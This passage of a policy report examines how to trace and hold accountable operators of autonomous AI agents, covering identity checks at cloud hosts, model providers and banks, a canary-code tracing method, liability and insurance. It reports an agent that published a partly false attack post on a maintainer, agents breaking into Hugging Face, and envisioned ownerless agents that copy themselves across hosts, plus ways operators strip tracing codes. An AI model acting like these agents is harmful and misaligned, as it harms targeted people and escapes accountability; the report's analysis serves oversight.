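| Cloud host | Payment details, and identity documents if it asks for them | US: a proposal covering foreign customers; India: validated names and addresses | Home computers, stolen accounts, lax hosts abroad |
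| Model provider | The paying account and the text it sends | The EU's AI Act requires no identity check on customers | Downloaded models, resellers, stolen accounts |
| Bank or payment firm | The account holder's legal identity | Identity checks in the US, the EU and most other countries | Borrowed accounts, privately held cryptocurrency, free services |
| Domain registrar | Contact details | EU: registrars must have procedures to verify them | False details, free addresses on someone else's domain |
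| App store | The developer's identity | EU: identity details from commercial sellers | Agents that people install from elsewhere |
| Large platform | Email address, phone number, behaviour | EU: identity details from commercial sellers, not ordinary users | Free accounts |

MJ Rathbun needed very few of these. Its blog used a free GitHub address, so no registrar was involved, and it bought nothing from its victim. GitHub hosted both the account and the blog and could have removed them, but removal would not have identified the operator. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

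**Cloud hosts.** The US Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of January 2024 would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Its stated purpose is to help law enforcement against malicious cyber activity. Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists no step after the consultation ended on 29 April 2024. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. Without a final rule, American hosts can largely decide how much identity information to ask for.

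A newer American rule does make some data centres look into their customers, but BIS (2026), the export control agency, presents it as a way to stop companies getting around chip restrictions by renting access abroad. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A single H100 can hold a 32-billion-parameter model, so the rule has almost no bearing on one person renting one machine.

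India and China go further. Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency has required cloud and virtual server companies to record customers' validated names and addresses and keep them for at least five years. China's Cybersecurity Law requires users to give their real identities for services including internet access and domain registration. A victim abroad still needs help from Indian or Chinese authorities to learn the operator's name.

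**Model providers.** A provider knows which account paid for each request to its models, but not what the agent then did with the answer. The victim knows only what the agent did. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two. In Shambaugh's case it could have worked like this:

1. An authorised investigator, such as the police or GitHub's abuse team, replies to the agent on GitHub and includes an unusual code, such as RMA-7T4Q19.
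2. The agent's scaffolding passes the reply to the model, so the code enters the provider's logs.
3. The investigator notes when the agent responded and sends the code and a narrow time window to the provider.
4. The provider searches its logs for that window and finds the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer and preserve evidence for a court.

Switching between providers would not have protected the operator, because at least one model had to read the reply and the investigator would only have had to ask every likely provider. A more careful operator could have software reword all incoming text before the model sees it, which would remove the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also put the signal in content that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of subject, layout and style on a web page. If the operator removes that content, the agent can no longer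 do its job properly. In their tests, the simple codes worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide, and the signals in task content survived deliberate attempts to remove them.

The method works only if the provider keeps the text its models receive and the agent stays around long enough to read something. It doesn't cover models running on the operator's own hardware. Chocron and colleagues consider this gap tolerable because serious attackers also use commercial models. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. The NCSC's November report of attackers using cheap open models weakens this argument.

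**Payment firms.** Unlike most hosts, a bank has usually checked its customer's identity. But it sees only a payment of perhaps £15 a month to a cloud company and has no reason to connect this with an agent. Its records become useful once an investigator knows which host the agent used and can ask who paid the bill.

### Whether rules on checkpoints can replace rules on agents

Since these companies already exist and already keep customer records, a government might regulate them and leave agents alone. The argument would go roughly like this:

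1. An agent can do serious harm only with computers, money or accounts that other people control.
2. The companies that control these things can find out who their customers are.
3. Governments can compel those companies to check, because they are few and easy to find.
4. Turning away anonymous customers does less damage than letting harmful agents through.

If all this were true, nobody would need to register an agent or inspect its software.

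Large operations do depend on other people's resources. In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, the policy writer Dean Ball points out that AI models, unlike most software, cost a meaningful amount to run, and argues that this is the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can copy themselves. Someone who wants to run 10,000 agents has to pay for a lot of hardware. The limit is very weak for a single agent. A downloaded model on a home computer costs its owner little more than electricity, and a post like the one about Shambaugh needs only a free account.

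Customer checks are also less effective than they appear when accounts can change hands. If criminals controlled 1 in 1,000 accounts at a host with 2 million verified customers, they would have 2,000 verified identities. The real owners might notice a large bill but overlook a small one. Like personhood credentials, customer checks mainly hinder someone who needs thousands of accounts, but they also give investigators a starting point.

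A government's power to compel the relevant companies is mostly limited to large domestic ones. About half of the exposed OpenClaw instances in March were on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which an American or British regulator cannot simply order to hand over a customer's name. The regulator could tell domestic websites to block traffic from foreign hosts that don't cooperate, but this would also block those hosts' honest customers.

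Even domestic services are a problem when they are small. An open-source project run by volunteers has no staff to examine identity documents, and the EU exempts small companies from its rule on identifying commercial sellers for a similar reason. Open-source projects can at least write their own rules for contributors. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compared six projects' policies and found that only matplotlib and LLVM, a set of programming tools, covered agents acting without a human. The other four made "the contributor" responsible, which is little help if no person fits that description. After the attack on Shambaugh, someone proposed an amendment for SymPy, a mathematics library, but the project closed the proposal without adopting it, and the wider question was still open on 7 May.

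The hardest disagreement is about anonymity. Ball would end it for anyone renting computing power on a large scale but preserve it for speech, with a proof of personhood where websites want one. This division has the advantage of protecting whistleblowers and people with violent former partners. But it would also protect whoever was behind the attack on Shambaugh, which was speech and needed hardly any computing power. A personhood credential would have shown only that some person was responsible for the account. To trace every such post, a government would have to require a real name from everyone who comments on a website.

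Checkpoints would also concentrate power. If a few cloud companies, model providers and card networks had to refuse suspicious customers, someone whom all of them wrongly rejected could barely use an agent. Companies that could be fined only for accepting the wrong customers would tend to reject too many. Some might also use safety as a reason to exclude competitors, which Amazon is already suspected of doing in its dispute with Perplexity. A right to a prompt explanation and an outside appeal would reduce the problem, though an appeal would still take time.

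The case for relying on checkpoints is good when an agent has to move money or use a lot of hardware. Whoever runs the checkpoint already knows the customer or could be required to identify them, and refusing service prevents much of the harm. The case is poor for an agent that publishes an attack, because the resources it needs are free or nearly free.

### Suing the operator

The law can deter the person who runs an agent without controlling the agent. A court needs a defendant, a legal wrong and enough evidence to connect them. Chocron and colleagues think existing methods of investigation can trace individual incidents, and that the difficulty is doing so thousands of times. Shambaugh's path through GitHub and Google was slow but not impossible, which supports their first claim.

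A court might also have had little reason to order GitHub to reveal anything, because Shambaugh may not have had a plausible legal claim. He told Weiss that he did not consider the post libellous because, in his view, its false parts did not seriously damage his reputation. A rule that makes operators responsible for their agents does not help a victim whose injury the law doesn't recognise.

Where the harm is unlawful, the strongest case is for *strict liability*, under which the defendant pays even if no one can prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil argued for it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), mainly for the developers of advanced AI. The same reasoning applies to operators, who choose the agent's instructions, its tools and how closely to watch it. An outsider can rarely prove that any of these choices was careless. The public learned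 about the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" only because the operator volunteered it. Strict liability would be harsh on a hobbyist whose agent was hijacked, but the person the agent harmed had even less chance to prevent it.

The economist Steven Shavell's classic objection, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), is that liability deters badly when those who cause harm cannot pay for it or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Both problems arise with AI agents. If an agent does £10,000 of damage and its operator has a 1 in 20 chance of being found, the expected penalty is £500. To make up for the 19 cases in which nobody pays, a court would have to award £200,000, and many people who run agents at home don't have that much. Liability therefore deters a company with assets and a public name far more than it deters an anonymous individual.

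### Presumptions against missing records

An operator who keeps no log can benefit in court, because the victim has to prove what happened. A legislature could reverse this by having courts assume the facts least favorable to an operator who cannot produce a log. Under that rule, if Shambaugh had a valid claim and had found the operator, and the operator had no log, a court could have assumed that the operator ordered the attack. An operator who had left the agent to act on its own would therefore want a log to prove it.

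Existing law only partly addresses operators who do not cooperate. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can presume that software was defective if its manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But the directive makes manufacturers and similar businesses liable, not private users. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate someone for an insulting blog post. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have extended a similar presumption to users of high-risk systems, but the Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

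In US federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule applies to records that the party should have preserved for a lawsuit it could foresee. An operator whose software never wrote a log has probably not lost a record under this rule.

A broader presumption would push private individuals to keep a near-complete record of their own errands, and an operator who controls the log can falsify it. It would be fairer to limit the presumption to agents that can spend money or publish under their own accounts, and to accept a provider's or host's records in place of the operator's. Even then, the presumption would take effect only once someone had found the operator.

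### Insurance and procurement

Compulsory insurance addresses Shavell's worry about defendants who can't pay. If 1 agent in 10,000 caused £50,000 of damage each year, cover would cost an average of £5 per agent per year, plus the insurer's expenses. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can also make their customers safer by charging careless customers more and requiring precautions. An insurer might give a discount for a spending cap or a log stored with someone else.

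In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were much more doubtful, arguing that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to reduce risk. Agents seem a clear example of the information problem, because the £5 above depends on an accident rate that nobody has measured, and an operator can change the model or the instructions the day after buying the policy. Shambaugh told an audience of actuaries that such risks were hard to price without a legal framework that settles who is responsible.

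Drivers buy compulsory insurance partly because cars have number plates and the police check them. An OpenClaw agent has no equivalent of a number plate, so some service, perhaps the cloud host or GitHub, would have to require proof of insurance before giving it access. An operator who avoids identity checks would avoid insurance checks in the same places.

Procurement conditions bind only suppliers that want government contracts. Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese argued in *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021) that governments can use their contracts to set standards for AI where no general law exists. A supplier has to identify itself and provide evidence to get the contract, so there is no anonymous party to trace. Gottheimer's bill would use federal purchasing in this way. But MJ Rathbun's operator was not selling anything, so no clause in a government contract would have applied to them.

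Government purchasing conditions could still affect uncooperative operators through their suppliers. A government that spends heavily on cloud services could buy only from hosts that verify all their customers, and only from model providers that answer authorised tracing requests within a day. Large companies might accept these conditions to keep the government's business. Small hosts might decide that the paperwork costs more than the contract is worth, so customers who want to stay anonymous would have a reason to move to them.

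### Agents that nobody runs

All these legal measures assume there is a person or company to hold responsible. Ball expects there to be agents that pay for their own computers and move copies of themselves between hosts, so that no human owns them. He reports meeting people who intend to release such agents. OpenAI could still have switched off the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because their models stayed on its machines.

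Ball argues against banning ownerless agents altogether, because a ban would push agents that could work lawfully into crime. He would give them persistent identifiers, bar them by default from buying land or operating heavy machinery, and freeze the assets of those that break the law. But blacklisting an identifier would do little to restrain an agent that can discard it and rent computers with stolen cards. If someone released the agent deliberately, that person could still be sued or prosecuted, but a judgment against them would not stop the agent.
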